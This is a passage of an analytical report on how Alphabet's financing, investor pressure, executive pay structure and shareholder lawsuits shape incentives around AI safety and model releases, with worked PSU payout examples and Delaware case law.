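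Alphabet first saved money by returning less to shareholders through share buybacks. It spent 27% less on them in 2025 than in 2024, and nothing in the third quarter of 2026. It also borrowed more, and its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript of the July 2026 earnings call. Over the following three months, it sold another $28.7 billion of notes, a form of tradable debt.

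Alphabet also increased its June 2026 share sale from $80 billion to about $84.75 billion. Berkshire's part was about $10 billion and the public offerings were about $35 billion, with the rest left for open-market sales.

By the end of June, Alphabet had raised $49.6 billion, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). This is about $5 billion more than the planned offerings and the Berkshire sale combined, probably because the banks handling the offerings used an option to buy extra shares.

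Berkshire also bought shares outside its deal with Alphabet. Insider Monkey's *Warren Buffett’s Empire Just Made a Massive AI Bet Nobody Saw Coming* reported that by the end of June it had increased its stake by 83% to nearly 106 million shares, worth about $37.8 billion. Buffett, who had stepped down as Berkshire's chief executive, said the investment was his idea.

### Does outside money give investors more influence?

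The June share sale barely changed the founders' voting power. Even if all of Berkshire's shares had been Class A, they would have carried less than 1% of the votes. Noteholders can demand repayment when the notes fall due, but they have no vote on directors or AI policy.

Investors could still influence Alphabet by refusing to buy its next issue of shares or bonds, or by demanding a lower share price or a higher interest rate. This gives them more bargaining power than they had in 2024, when the company spent $62 billion buying back its own shares. But investors lose that power once they have bought new shares, because Alphabet keeps the money even if they later sell.

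Their leverage depends on whether Alphabet could manage without them. It had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September 2026, which would last about seven years at the third quarter's rate of shortfall. If the shortfall rose to between $21 billion and $31 billion a quarter, as Alphabet's spending range implied for the end of 2026, the money would last two to three years.

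Both estimates are rough. The securities include shares in other companies, whose value can fall quickly. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on such investments in the third quarter, partly because of SpaceX. But cash from operations should grow as Google Cloud's customers pay for services they have already ordered. In July, Ashkenazi told analysts that Alphabet did not plan to sell more shares beyond the open-market programme, which she linked to taxes on employees' stock awards. Analysts nevertheless expected free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable.

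Alphabet therefore needs outside investors to keep increasing its spending at this pace, but not to survive. It could do without them by building fewer data centres. Investors' influence is strongest over how much Alphabet spends, and much weaker over how carefully it tests a model.

The share price has already reacted to the spending. Kataria (2026) wrote in *Alphabet postQ* that Alphabet's shares dipped in July 2026 after it reported negative free cash flow and raised its spending plans, even though revenue was 2.2% above analysts' average forecast. After the October results, the shares fell between 8.7% and 11% in evening trading, according to news reports. Spending was only one possible reason for the October fall, since profit had also missed forecasts and advertising was growing more slowly.

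Pressure from investors worried about low returns could slow the development of more powerful models if it led Alphabet to build less. But Alphabet can also improve its returns by selling more of what it has built, which gives Google's managers a reason to release models sooner and put them in more products.

Heavy spending also makes it more expensive to delay a model. Servers lose value whether or not Google has a new model to run on them. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation on its property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that the company has also made $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run beyond 2031. Alphabet will have to pay many of these bills even if Google holds back a model for six months.

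If Google delayed a Gemini model for safety reasons, it could rent some of the servers set aside for that model to cloud customers and recover part of the cost. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google Cloud would have earned more revenue if it had been able to meet demand. Alphabet's shortage of computing capacity could therefore make a safety delay cheaper.

### What analysts ask Pichai

Large investors can question management privately, but quarterly earnings calls are a public record of what financial analysts ask. Executives present the results, then take questions, mostly from banks and research firms that advise investors on whether to buy the stock.

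Nine analysts asked questions on each of Alphabet's earnings calls in February and April 2026 (*2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026; *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). AI came up in almost every exchange. They asked how Google would earn money from AI searches, when it would put advertisements in the Gemini app, whether it could build enough data centres and how profitable its largest AI contracts would be. None asked about AI safety on either call.

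In February, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked Alphabet's executives what kept them up at night. Pichai answered that the top question was computing capacity, including shortages of power, land and supplies. He did not mention the risk that a model might cause serious harm.

On those two calls, executives mostly spoke of responsibility in relation to money. Ashkenazi said in February that Alphabet would invest in a "fiscally responsible way". In April, Pichai said a framework for judging returns on investment was helping the company "navigate this moment responsibly". He mentioned safety in February, but only when describing Waymo's driverless cars.

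Some analysts have directly pressed Google to move faster. On a July 2026 call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release Gemini models more quickly, given the pace of its competitors. Pichai replied that Google would continue to speed up and planned to release models almost monthly. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay among the best models, and how Google would catch up in coding.

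Investors may care about safety even though analysts didn't ask about it. Analysts' job is to forecast profits, and most had time for only one or two questions. If Google had just lost a large customer over a safety failure, they would probably have asked about it. But Pichai hears every quarter that investors want growth, capacity and better models, and there is no similar public occasion when they ask him what he has decided not to release.

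Pichai's answers also show that Alphabet is willing to give up some revenue for a longer-term goal. When an analyst asked in April how he divided scarce computing power, he said he started with what Google DeepMind needed to train the most advanced models. Alphabet could have sold more capacity to Cloud customers instead. The company still partly operates as its founders promised in 2004, by putting the long term first, though the long-term goal here is a more capable model.

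### Whether markets reward speed or caution

One argument for trusting markets to discourage recklessness is that investors have a lot to lose from a serious AI accident. Alphabet could face lawsuits and new regulation, and could lose customers who no longer trusted its products. Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies, so an accident that damaged the whole economy would hurt them far beyond their stake in Alphabet. If one mistake in an advertisement could contribute to a $100 billion loss, a cyberattack that relied on Gemini might cost much more.

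This argument works best for harm that is easy to see and trace back to Google, and is weaker for disasters that are unlikely in any one year. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, even if the damage to the public is far larger. An investor who expects to sell within a year may also ignore a danger that would probably appear later.

The evidence of pressure to release models quickly is more direct. Alphabet's shares rose after the release of Gemini 3, an analyst asked Pichai for faster releases, and the company needs revenue to justify its data centres. None of this shows that an investor asked Google to skip a safety test. But an executive who postponed a model would have to explain an immediate loss of revenue without being able to prove that the delay had prevented an accident.

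Google can still restrict a model without an obvious penalty from investors. On the day of its October 2026 results, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which has advanced cybersecurity abilities, and said that only a group of trusted cyber defenders would get it at first. The shares fell sharply that evening, but press reports attributed the fall to profits, advertising and spending. This is limited evidence, because Google had released another new model, Gemini 4 Argon, two weeks earlier, and holding back its main product for months would be far more expensive.

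Investors also rely on information that Google controls. If its testers found that a model could help someone build a weapon and the company released it anyway, the share price could not reflect that finding until someone disclosed it or used the model to cause harm.

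## What executives are paid for

Alphabet's share price determines most of what its top executives earn. Sundar Pichai's salary of $2 million has not changed since 2020, and he gets no annual bonus. Almost all the rest of his pay is stock.

### Who sets the pay

The board's compensation committee, made up of three independent directors, decides what the top executives earn. Managers first draw up recommendations using pay data from eleven companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Another of the eleven is Salesforce, where the committee's chair, Robin Washington, is a senior executive. The committee then takes advice from two consulting firms that do no other work for Alphabet.

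Under the charter of Alphabet's Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee, Pichai may not be present when the committee discusses or votes on his pay. The directors must also consider any substantiated misconduct or allegations of misconduct.

Executives receive a salary, the Google Stock Units (GSUs) that other employees also get, and Performance Stock Units (PSUs). Both kinds of unit turn into Class C shares, but the number of shares from PSUs depends on how Alphabet's total shareholder return ranks against those of the other companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Total shareholder return is the change in share price plus dividends.

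### How a PSU pays out

The table shows the payout scale in the PSU agreement that Alphabet (2026) published with its first-quarter results. The last column applies the scale to one of Pichai's two $63 million blocks (tranches) of PSUs, at the share price Alphabet used to set the size of the award.

| Alphabet's rank | PSUs earned, as a share of target | Value at the original share price |
|---|---|---|
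| Below the 25th percentile | 0% | $0 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | $31.5 million |
| 55th percentile | 100% | $63 million |
| 75th percentile or higher | 200% | $126 million |

Between these points, the payout rises in a straight line. If Alphabet finished at the 65th percentile, ahead of about 65% of the other companies, it would be halfway between the 55th and the 75th:

100% + (65 − 55) ÷ (75 − 55) × 100% = 150%

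Pichai would then receive one and a half times the target number of shares, worth $94.5 million at the original price. Each percentile gained between the 55th and the 75th is worth about $3.2 million per tranche, three times as much as one gained between the 25th and the 55th. He earns nothing extra for ranking above the 75th percentile.

Alphabet calculates the return from average share prices over the 90 days before the period starts and over its last 90 days. A one-day fall of 8%, like the one after Bard's mistake in 2023, would change the final average by little more than a tenth of a percent. Even a long slump would not reduce the number of PSUs Pichai earns if the shares recovered before the last 90 days. This gives him some room to delay a model early in the period, but much less near the end.

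Pichai earned the maximum on his previous award because Alphabet returned 203.65% over the three years to December 2025, ranking at the 92.86th percentile. A tranche with a target value of $63 million became about 1.35 million shares, worth roughly $450 million when he received them in February 2026. Alphabet's rank doubled the number of shares, and most of the remaining increase came from the higher share price.

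### Pichai's 2026 award

On March 4, 2026, the committee approved Pichai's latest award, which is meant to cover three years. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the award's parts.

| Part of the award | Target value | Maximum at original prices | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSUs | $84 million | $84 million | Staying in the job until January 2029 |
| PSUs, first tranche | $63 million | $126 million | Shareholder return, 2026–2027 |
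| PSUs, second tranche | $63 million | $126 million | Shareholder return, 2026–2028 |
| Waymo units | about $130 million | $260 million | Growth in Waymo's value per unit |
| Wing units | about $45 million | $90 million | Growth in the drone delivery company Wing's value per unit |
| Total | about $385 million | $686 million | |

*Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai's new $692 million compensation package* (Munis, 2026) gives a total of $692 million, which matches the maximum plus three years' salary. Pichai could receive more if share prices rise, or far less if the performance units pay nothing.

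At target value, about 78% of Sundar Pichai's 2026 award depends on performance. The share was 60% in his 2022 award and 43% in 2019, according to Alphabet. In 2022 the committee also raised the performance target from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

The increase in Pichai's award since 2022 comes entirely from new units in Waymo and Wing. The GSUs and PSUs have the same target values as in 2022, so 60% of the award in Alphabet stock still depends on performance. The new units make up 45% of the whole award, and a delay to Gemini would probably have little effect on their value. In that respect, less of Pichai's pay depends on the AI race than if the committee had given him another $175 million in PSUs instead.

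The Waymo units also give Pichai a financial interest in one kind of AI safety, since a series of serious crashes would make the driverless taxi company less valuable. But the units reward only growth in Waymo's value, which can also come from expanding quickly into new cities. Until Waymo's shares trade publicly, the compensation committee determines that value. The growth targets are blank in the published version of Alphabet's *Bet Performance Unit Agreement* (2026), so investors can't tell how fast Waymo's value has to grow for him to earn the full amount.

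### No measure of AI safety

Neither the PSU formula nor the terms of the Waymo units include a measure of AI safety, security or legal compliance. Alphabet says relative shareholder return is the only financial measure in its 2025 executive pay programme, and it lists no other measure among the most important.

Safety could still affect pay when the committee decides the size of an award. For the other top executives, the committee considers their role, impact and individual performance, along with the company's results. The directors could give someone a smaller award after a reckless release, but they have not said that they weigh AI safety or that they have ever reduced an award because of it.

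In 2022, Alphabet introduced an annual bonus of up to $2 million for senior vice presidents and tied it to social and environmental goals. The committee ended the bonus in February 2025 and moved the $2 million into PSUs, which use shareholder return as their only performance measure.

As a result, Kent Walker, who oversees responsible AI development, and Philipp Schindler, who runs sales, have the same performance measure even though their jobs can put them on opposite sides of a dispute. In 2026 Walker's target award was $20 million in GSUs and $9 million in PSUs, while Schindler's was $26 million in GSUs and $16 million in PSUs. If Walker persuaded Pichai to postpone a profitable model and Alphabet slipped in the ranking as a result, Walker's own pay would fall.

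The public knows even less about pay at Google DeepMind. US companies must disclose the pay of their chief executive, their finance chief and their three other highest-paid executive officers. Demis Hassabis was not one of Alphabet's executive officers when he led the laboratory, so the company did not have to publish his pay, however large it was. He or his successor may have safety targets, but outsiders cannot check.

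### When Alphabet could withhold or recover pay

A clawback lets a company take back money it has already paid. Alphabet adopted its clawback policy in October 2023 because SEC and Nasdaq rules required one. Those rules cover pay that executives received on the basis of incorrect accounts. The PSU agreement likewise allows recovery only if misconduct forces Alphabet to correct its financial statements or if stock exchange rules require repayment.

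A safety failure would therefore not trigger the clawback by itself. If Gemini helped someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, but Alphabet had reported its revenue and profit correctly, Pichai could keep the shares he had already received.

If Alphabet dismissed Pichai "for cause", he would forfeit all his unvested stock. Under the agreement, cause includes a material violation of a law that applies to the business, a material violation of company policy, and deliberate conduct that seriously damages Alphabet's finances or reputation. An executive who knowingly broke California's law on frontier models might meet that definition, but one who made an honest misjudgement about a model probably would not.

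Refusing a lawful order from the board is also cause for dismissal. If the directors told Pichai to hold back a model and he refused, he would have at least 30 days after a written warning to comply before they could dismiss him on that ground. This gives the board a strong financial hold over him, but he would risk the same loss by refusing a lawful order to release a model he considered dangerous.

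Resigning in protest would also cost Pichai money. He can keep part of his performance award if he leaves for a "good reason", such as a cut in his pay or authority, but the listed reasons do not include a disagreement over safety.

Forfeiture also becomes less of a threat over time because Pichai's GSUs vest monthly. A third will have vested by the end of 2026.

### Does long vesting discourage risk?

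The compensation committee argues that its awards focus executives on long-term value and discourage "short-term risk taking at the expense of long-term results". Executives receive most of their pay in stock over several years, so they lose money if a bad decision later hurts the company. Alphabet bars them from hedging against a fall in its share price. It requires Pichai to own at least $35 million of its stock, and senior vice presidents at least $7.5 million.

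Executives lose money when the shares fall. In 2022 Alphabet's return ranked at the 14th percentile. The average pay of the top executives other than Pichai that year was minus $15 million under an SEC measure that counts changes in the value of unvested stock. An executive who expected a model to cause a public disaster within two years would have a strong financial reason to stop it.

The argument is weaker for dangers that take longer to appear. The last part of Pichai's 2026 award vests around the start of 2029. If Google released a model in 2027 and its worst effects became clear in 2031, he could have sold most of the shares by then. He must keep $35 million in stock, about a tenth of the $336 million that vested for him in 2025.

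The PSU scale can also make a gamble look attractive. Suppose Google could release a model immediately and finish at the 75th percentile, or spend six more months testing it and finish at the 65th. Testing would earn Pichai 150% of his target, while releasing immediately would earn him 200%, or nothing if the model caused a disaster that pushed Alphabet below the 25th percentile. The immediate release would earn him more PSUs on average if the chance of disaster was below 25%.

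These numbers are invented, and Pichai has much more to lose than PSUs. In a disaster he could lose his job and reputation, and all his Alphabet stock would fall in value. But the example shows that vesting over several years does not make an executive's losses proportionate to the harm. A PSU tranche can pay no less than zero, whether Alphabet loses one large customer in the accident or thousands of people die.

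Ranking Alphabet against other companies also means that Pichai could receive the maximum number of PSUs even after an AI catastrophe that damaged the whole economy. Most companies' shares would fall, so Alphabet might keep its place, though his PSUs would be worth less.

The ranking compares Alphabet with banks, drug companies and retailers as well as AI developers, because the S&P 100 includes all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Pichai received the award, and they will stay out of the comparison even if they go public, because the agreement uses the index as it stood on the grant date. But investors' hopes for Gemini affect Alphabet's share price, so falling behind OpenAI could easily lower Alphabet's rank against companies outside AI.

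### The 2026 vote on pay

Every three years, Alphabet's shareholders cast an advisory say-on-pay vote to approve or reject top executives' pay. The June 2026 vote was 80.75% in favor, the lowest support for any item the board recommended.

Alphabet's outside shareholders were either divided almost evenly over the pay programme or mostly opposed to it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support was only 40.7% without Class B shares, and concludes that most outside votes opposed the programme. However, 40.7% is the lowest figure the counts allow. If Page and Brin voted all their shares in favour and the other Class B holders did not vote, support among other shareholders was about 51%.

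It is unclear from the result what these investors disliked. The size of Pichai's new award is an obvious candidate, because the proxy statement described it six weeks before the meeting. Others may have objected to the GSUs, which pay out however badly Alphabet performs against other companies. Nothing in the result suggests that investors wanted executives to earn more for safety.

The official pay table also makes Pichai's earnings hard to follow, because companies report stock awards in the year they grant them. The table puts his 2025 pay at $10.9 million, of which $8.8 million was for personal security. He received no new stock award that year, and the total leaves out the $336 million of earlier awards that vested.

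Shareholders will next vote on executive pay in 2029, after Pichai's 2026 GSUs have vested and both PSU periods have ended. They can also say then how often they want such votes. Until then, their only way to protest pay is to vote against compensation committee members.

### How Microsoft ties pay to security

Microsoft's plan to tie executive pay to cybersecurity offers a comparison for AI safety. In April 2024 a US government review board found that avoidable failures at the company had let hackers linked to China read American officials' email. Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July, one-third of the individual-performance part of each top executive's bonus would depend solely on cybersecurity.

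Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year that ended in June 2024, before the new rule took effect. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of stock awards. A security target that affects only part of a bonus has little effect on total pay when stock awards are this large.

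It is hard to tell whether the change made Microsoft's products safer. The pay rule did not prevent a serious failure in its first thirteen months. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier update had not fully fixed. This does not prove that the rule failed, since some of the code was old and there might have been more attacks without the rule.

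AI safety would be harder for Alphabet to measure than security, because a model's dangerous abilities may stay hidden until someone tests for them, whereas hackers expose weak security whether or not a company looks for it. If executives earned more when testers reported fewer dangers, they would have a reason to test less. The committee could instead pay them for completing agreed tests before every release and fixing serious problems on time, and have an outside evaluator check the results. The auditor that Google promised to hire under the White House accord could do this, as long as the executives whose pay depended on the results did not choose the auditor.

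The compensation committee could add such a measure without a shareholder vote. Walker, Schindler and the other two senior executives receive new awards every year, so the measure could apply to them from spring 2027. Pichai's current award runs until the start of 2029, and Alphabet needs his written consent for any change to the PSU agreement that reduces his rights.

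## Lawsuits against directors

Shareholders who believe that Alphabet's directors or executives have harmed the company can sue them, and Page and Brin can't use their votes to block a lawsuit as they can a shareholder proposal. Even an employee who owns a single non-voting Class C share can sue.

Shareholders sue directors mainly through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf. If directors' misconduct costs Alphabet a billion dollars, any damages go to Alphabet because the company lost the money. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, but directors rarely choose to sue themselves.

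### From company records to a settlement

Delaware law governs the duties of Alphabet's directors, even when a California court hears the case. Before suing, a shareholder usually asks to see company records. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records to investigate wrongdoing if they have a credible basis for suspecting it.

The shareholder must then either ask the board to sue or show that the board can't judge the claim fairly. Delaware's Supreme Court set out the current test in 2021, in a case about Facebook. The shareholder must show that at least half of the directors gained personally from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or lack independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. On Alphabet's board, that means five directors out of ten. Even if a court accepted that Page, Brin and Pichai could not be impartial, the shareholder would still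 need to show the same for two of the seven independent directors.

The judge also decides whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would amount to a breach of duty, and dismisses the case if they would not. If the case survives, the board can try to take it over by appointing a special litigation committee. Its members investigate the claims and may ask the court to end the suit.

Few derivative suits reach trial. If the two sides settle, a judge has to approve the terms, because the settlement also ends the claims of shareholders who took no part.

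### When directors are liable

Directors do not break the law just because a decision turns out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and tried to serve the company, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise. If Alphabet's directors listened to Gemini's testers, weighed the risks and approved a release, the rule would probably protect them even if the model later caused severe damage.

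Delaware also lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and large companies generally do this. Plaintiffs seeking damages from directors therefore usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

Courts judge directors' oversight failures by a standard named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring serious risks, or if they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

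Some plaintiffs have defeated motions to dismiss in cases where people died. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle that case.

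Directors can avoid liability despite weak oversight, as they did at the software company SolarWinds. Hackers used its products to break into US government agencies in 2020. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but they had not reported to the full board on the subject for about two years. A Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors in 2022. He found the oversight poor, but saw no bad faith and no violation of the law by the company.

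Alphabet resembles SolarWinds more than Blue Bell, because it has a risk committee and says its full board regularly discusses AI.

Executives are easier to sue successfully than directors. A Delaware judge ruled in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them. Delaware companies cannot excuse officers from damages for gross negligence in derivative suits. Evidence of gross negligence could therefore be enough to win against Pichai as chief executive but not against John Hennessy, the board's chair. The plaintiff would still have to show that the board could not judge the claim.

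### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025, Delaware passed a law, Senate Bill 21, that makes shareholder suits harder in two ways.

The first change limits the records that shareholders can inspect. They can generally get formal documents, such as board minutes and materials given to directors, but they can get emails only in narrow circumstances. This matters for AI because the clearest warning about a Gemini model might be in a message that a researcher sent to an executive and that no director received.

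The new law also defines a controlling shareholder more narrowly. Someone with less than half of the votes now counts only if they hold at least a third and have real power over management. Page has about 27% of the votes and Brin about 25%, so neither qualifies alone. They could qualify together if a plaintiff showed an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding" between them. They have no known voting agreement, but a plaintiff could argue that their decades of working together amount to an understanding.

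That definition matters most when a founder has a personal interest in a deal, for example if Alphabet bought a company that Brin owned. The 2025 law protects such a deal from challenge if independent directors or the other shareholders properly approve it. By contrast, the founders gain from the release of an AI model in the same way as other shareholders. But the law also shields controlling shareholders, in that role, from damages for carelessness. If Page and Brin recklessly pushed Google to move faster, a plaintiff would have to sue them as directors or for disloyalty.

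### May directors put safety above profit?

Alphabet's directors may legally give up profit for safety in almost any realistic case, as long as they can connect the decision to the company's long-term interests.

The clearest limit on directors comes from a 2010 Delaware case about craigslist, the classified advertising website. Its two controlling shareholders wanted to preserve it as a community service and took steps to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever changing that. The judge struck down one of these measures, ruling that directors of a for-profit company cannot adopt a policy that openly rejects increasing its value for shareholders.

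Alphabet's directors could easily stay within that limit. If they delayed a Gemini model for six months, they could say that an accident would bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. A court would not check whether those costs exceeded the lost revenue.

The case would be harder if the directors were convinced that releasing a dangerous model would make money for Alphabet even after all fines and lawsuits, because third parties would suffer most of the harm. If they recorded that belief and still withheld the model, a shareholder could cite the craigslist ruling. But directors could seldom be so sure, and they could still reasonably argue that withholding the model protected the company's reputation.

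The business judgment rule allows directors to choose safety but does not require them to. It would also protect a board that carefully considered the same warning and released the model.

James McRitchie, a shareholder campaigner who has defended Rule 14a-8, tried to establish a broader duty by suing Meta's directors. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors harm them by increasing one company's profit at the expense of the wider economy. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, in 2024. It ruled that directors owe their duties to investors as shareholders of that company and do not have to protect the investors' other holdings.

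Under the ruling, an index fund can't sue Alphabet's directors for ignoring the damage an AI disaster would do to the many other companies in its portfolio. The directors may still consider such a disaster, since it would hurt Alphabet too.

Alphabet could change its directors' duties by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its rival Anthropic is one. The change would need the board's support and a majority of the votes, which Page and Brin together hold.

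### The 2020 settlement over harassment payouts

Neither of Alphabet's two large derivative settlements concerned AI, but both cases tested whether shareholders could hold its board to account.

The earlier case followed a 2018 report in the New York Times about Andy Rubin, who had led the development of Android. The plaintiffs said Google had investigated a sexual harassment complaint against him in 2014 and found it credible. The board's compensation committee approved a $90 million severance package instead of dismissing him without pay. The plaintiffs made similar claims about Amit Singhal, the former head of Search, whose package was worth up to $45 million. All the individual defendants, including both men, denied the allegations.

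The plaintiffs alleged that Page approved a $150 million stock award for Rubin during the investigation and obtained the committee's approval only later, according to the Superior Court of California, County of Santa Clara's *Order After Hearing on October 22, 2020* (2020). They cited board minutes and related emails that Alphabet had produced. After the 2025 change in Delaware law, shareholders would probably find such emails much harder to get. The plaintiffs also argued that the board could not judge the claims because Page and Brin controlled it.

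Alphabet's board authorized two of its members, Roger Ferguson and Ann Mather, to decide how to respond to the lawsuits. The board considered both independent, although both were defendants. After investigating for several months, they concluded that pursuing the claims was not in Alphabet's interests but recommended mediation, according to Alphabet's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2020).

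Alphabet agreed to spend $310 million over ten years on diversity and inclusion and to set up an advisory council on the subject. It also stopped requiring private arbitration of harassment claims and barred severance pay for people dismissed for misconduct or under investigation for sexual misconduct. The severance rule directly addressed the problem that led to the lawsuit. A comparable AI settlement might bar Google from releasing a model before completing certain tests.

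### The 2025 settlement over competition law

On December 3, 2021, two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Page, Brin, Pichai and other current and former directors. The funds, which had inspected board records before suing, said the board had ignored repeated warnings that Google was breaking competition law.

The case was then on hold for more than three years while government lawsuits against Google went ahead. Alphabet gave the funds' lawyers 133,000 documents to help them negotiate. The two sides met with a mediator three times and agreed on the main terms in March 2025. The directors denied wrongdoing and maintained that the funds had not shown that the board was incapable of judging the claims. Judge Rita Lin had not decided that question when the two sides settled.

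Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) contains four main commitments:

- Alphabet creates a Risk and Compliance Committee of the board.
- It maintains two groups of managers to oversee compliance at Google. The more senior one includes several executives who report directly to Pichai.
- It spends at least $500 million on compliance within ten years.
- It preserves the internal chat messages of employees once their records may be needed in a legal case.

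The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) described the deal as apparently one of the largest derivative settlements ever. But Alphabet spends the $500 million on its own staff and systems rather than paying it to shareholders. The figure is a minimum total, so it can include money the company would have spent anyway.

Lin was suspicious of the figure. At a hearing on July 8, 2025, she compared it to promising her teenage son a $15 allowance when he already gets $20. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, answered that the company had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on a project to centralise compliance, and that its total compliance spending was higher (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025).

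The settlement requires Alphabet to spend an average of $50 million a year, less than it spent on that one project in 2024. In 2025 the company earned $50 million of operating income about every three and a half hours. Feldman also said that Alphabet had spent nearly all of the $310 million from the 2020 settlement in five years instead of ten. Lin concluded that the new committee was the more valuable part of the deal.

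The terms do not mention AI. Feldman told Lin that the board could decide how to use the money, and that within two years most of it might go towards complying with AI regulation in Europe.

Lin gave final approval on September 30, 2025. Eslinger (2025) reported in *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* that the funds' lawyers had asked for $80 million in fees but received $37 million. Alphabet had promised to use its directors' insurance to cover as much of the fee as possible, so the directors probably paid little or nothing.

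Alphabet largely checks its own compliance with the settlement. It must keep records of what it has done, and the new committee must receive a progress report by the end of March 2027. The agreement does not appoint an outside monitor or require Alphabet to publish its spending. The court can still enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

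Most of the terms last at least four years, until September 2029. The board can change some of them earlier, including the one that created the committee, if it decides in good faith that they no longer serve Alphabet's interests. It would have to get advice from outside lawyers and give the funds' lawyers 30 days' notice. The board cannot change the spending commitment this way.

### What created the Risk and Compliance Committee

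Feldman told Lin that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that he did not believe Alphabet would have agreed to it otherwise. Patrick Coughlin, the funds' lawyer, said they had argued over the committee for about a year and a half and would not have settled without it.

The dates support what both lawyers said the suit had achieved, although they wanted Lin to approve the deal and so had reason to exaggerate. In July 2025, Alphabet's *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) confirmed that the committee did not yet exist. Lin entered the final judgment on October 22, and the committee's charter has the same date.

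In his letter in the 2026 proxy statement, Hennessy presented the committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and did not mention the lawsuit. There is no comparable evidence that shareholder votes played a part, and the 2024 proposal on AI principles and board oversight won little support.

The government competition cases gave the pension funds most of their evidence and bargaining power. Lin thought investigations, more than the shareholders' suit, had probably caused many of Alphabet's other compliance reforms. Alphabet had begun those reforms before the settlement but had resisted the committee.

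The committee may not solve the problem the funds complained about. Lin (2025) pointed out in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* that the funds had accused directors of ignoring warnings, while the settlement mainly ensured that directors would receive them. Coughlin answered at the hearing that some problems had never reached the board. The committee could help with those, but its members still owe their seats to Page and Brin.

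### Suing after an AI accident

Suppose Google released a Gemini model that helped attackers shut down hospitals, and Alphabet had to pay $20 billion in fines and damages. Patients could sue Google for their injuries. Shareholders could bring a derivative suit to recover the company's losses from its directors, and would probably begin by requesting the board's minutes.

If the minutes showed no discussion of dangerous AI, the shareholders could argue that Alphabet had no real system for overseeing it. They could also note that no committee charter names AI. Alphabet could respond by citing its annual risk assessment, its risk committee and the board's general discussions of AI. The SolarWinds case suggests that even a weak system may be enough.

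Even if the minutes showed that testers had warned the directors, the shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Directors who asked for more safeguards and then approved the release would probably not be held liable, even if the safeguards failed. They would be much more likely to be held liable if they heard that the model could disable hospitals and neither asked questions nor acted.

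The shareholders would have a stronger case if Google had broken the law. Delaware does not let directors knowingly break the law for profit, and the business judgment rule would not protect directors who did. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them. If Alphabet's directors knew Google was skipping a test it had committed to under that law, they could not defend the decision as an ordinary business risk.

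The White House accord could also make a suit easier to prove. If outside evaluators report to a board committee, as Google promised, their reports will show what the directors knew. Coughlin suggested at the hearing that technology companies may have avoided dedicated compliance committees partly because of this legal risk. A board that cared mainly about avoiding lawsuits might prefer vague reports, but if it heard nothing, it could face a claim that it had no oversight system.

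Investors might have an easier case if Alphabet had misled them. In 2018, Google found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data, and did not tell the public for about seven months. People who had bought Alphabet shares sued for securities fraud, and in 2024 a judge approved a $350 million settlement (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved*, 2024). In a securities case like this, the money goes to investors and their lawyers instead of the company.

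A similar suit could follow if Google hid a dangerous test result while assuring investors that its models were safe. The investors would have to show that Alphabet misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money. They would not have to prove that the board could not judge its own conduct. But they would have little to sue over if the company disclosed the danger and released the model anyway.

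All these suits are poor ways to stop a release. Until something goes wrong, shareholders usually have no loss to recover and may not have enough evidence of wrongdoing to see the board's records. They could ask a court to block a release, but a judge would be very reluctant to overrule the company on how likely an accident was. The courts are also slow. Nearly four years passed between the pension funds' complaint and the creation of the committee, and in that time Google launched Bard and several versions of Gemini.

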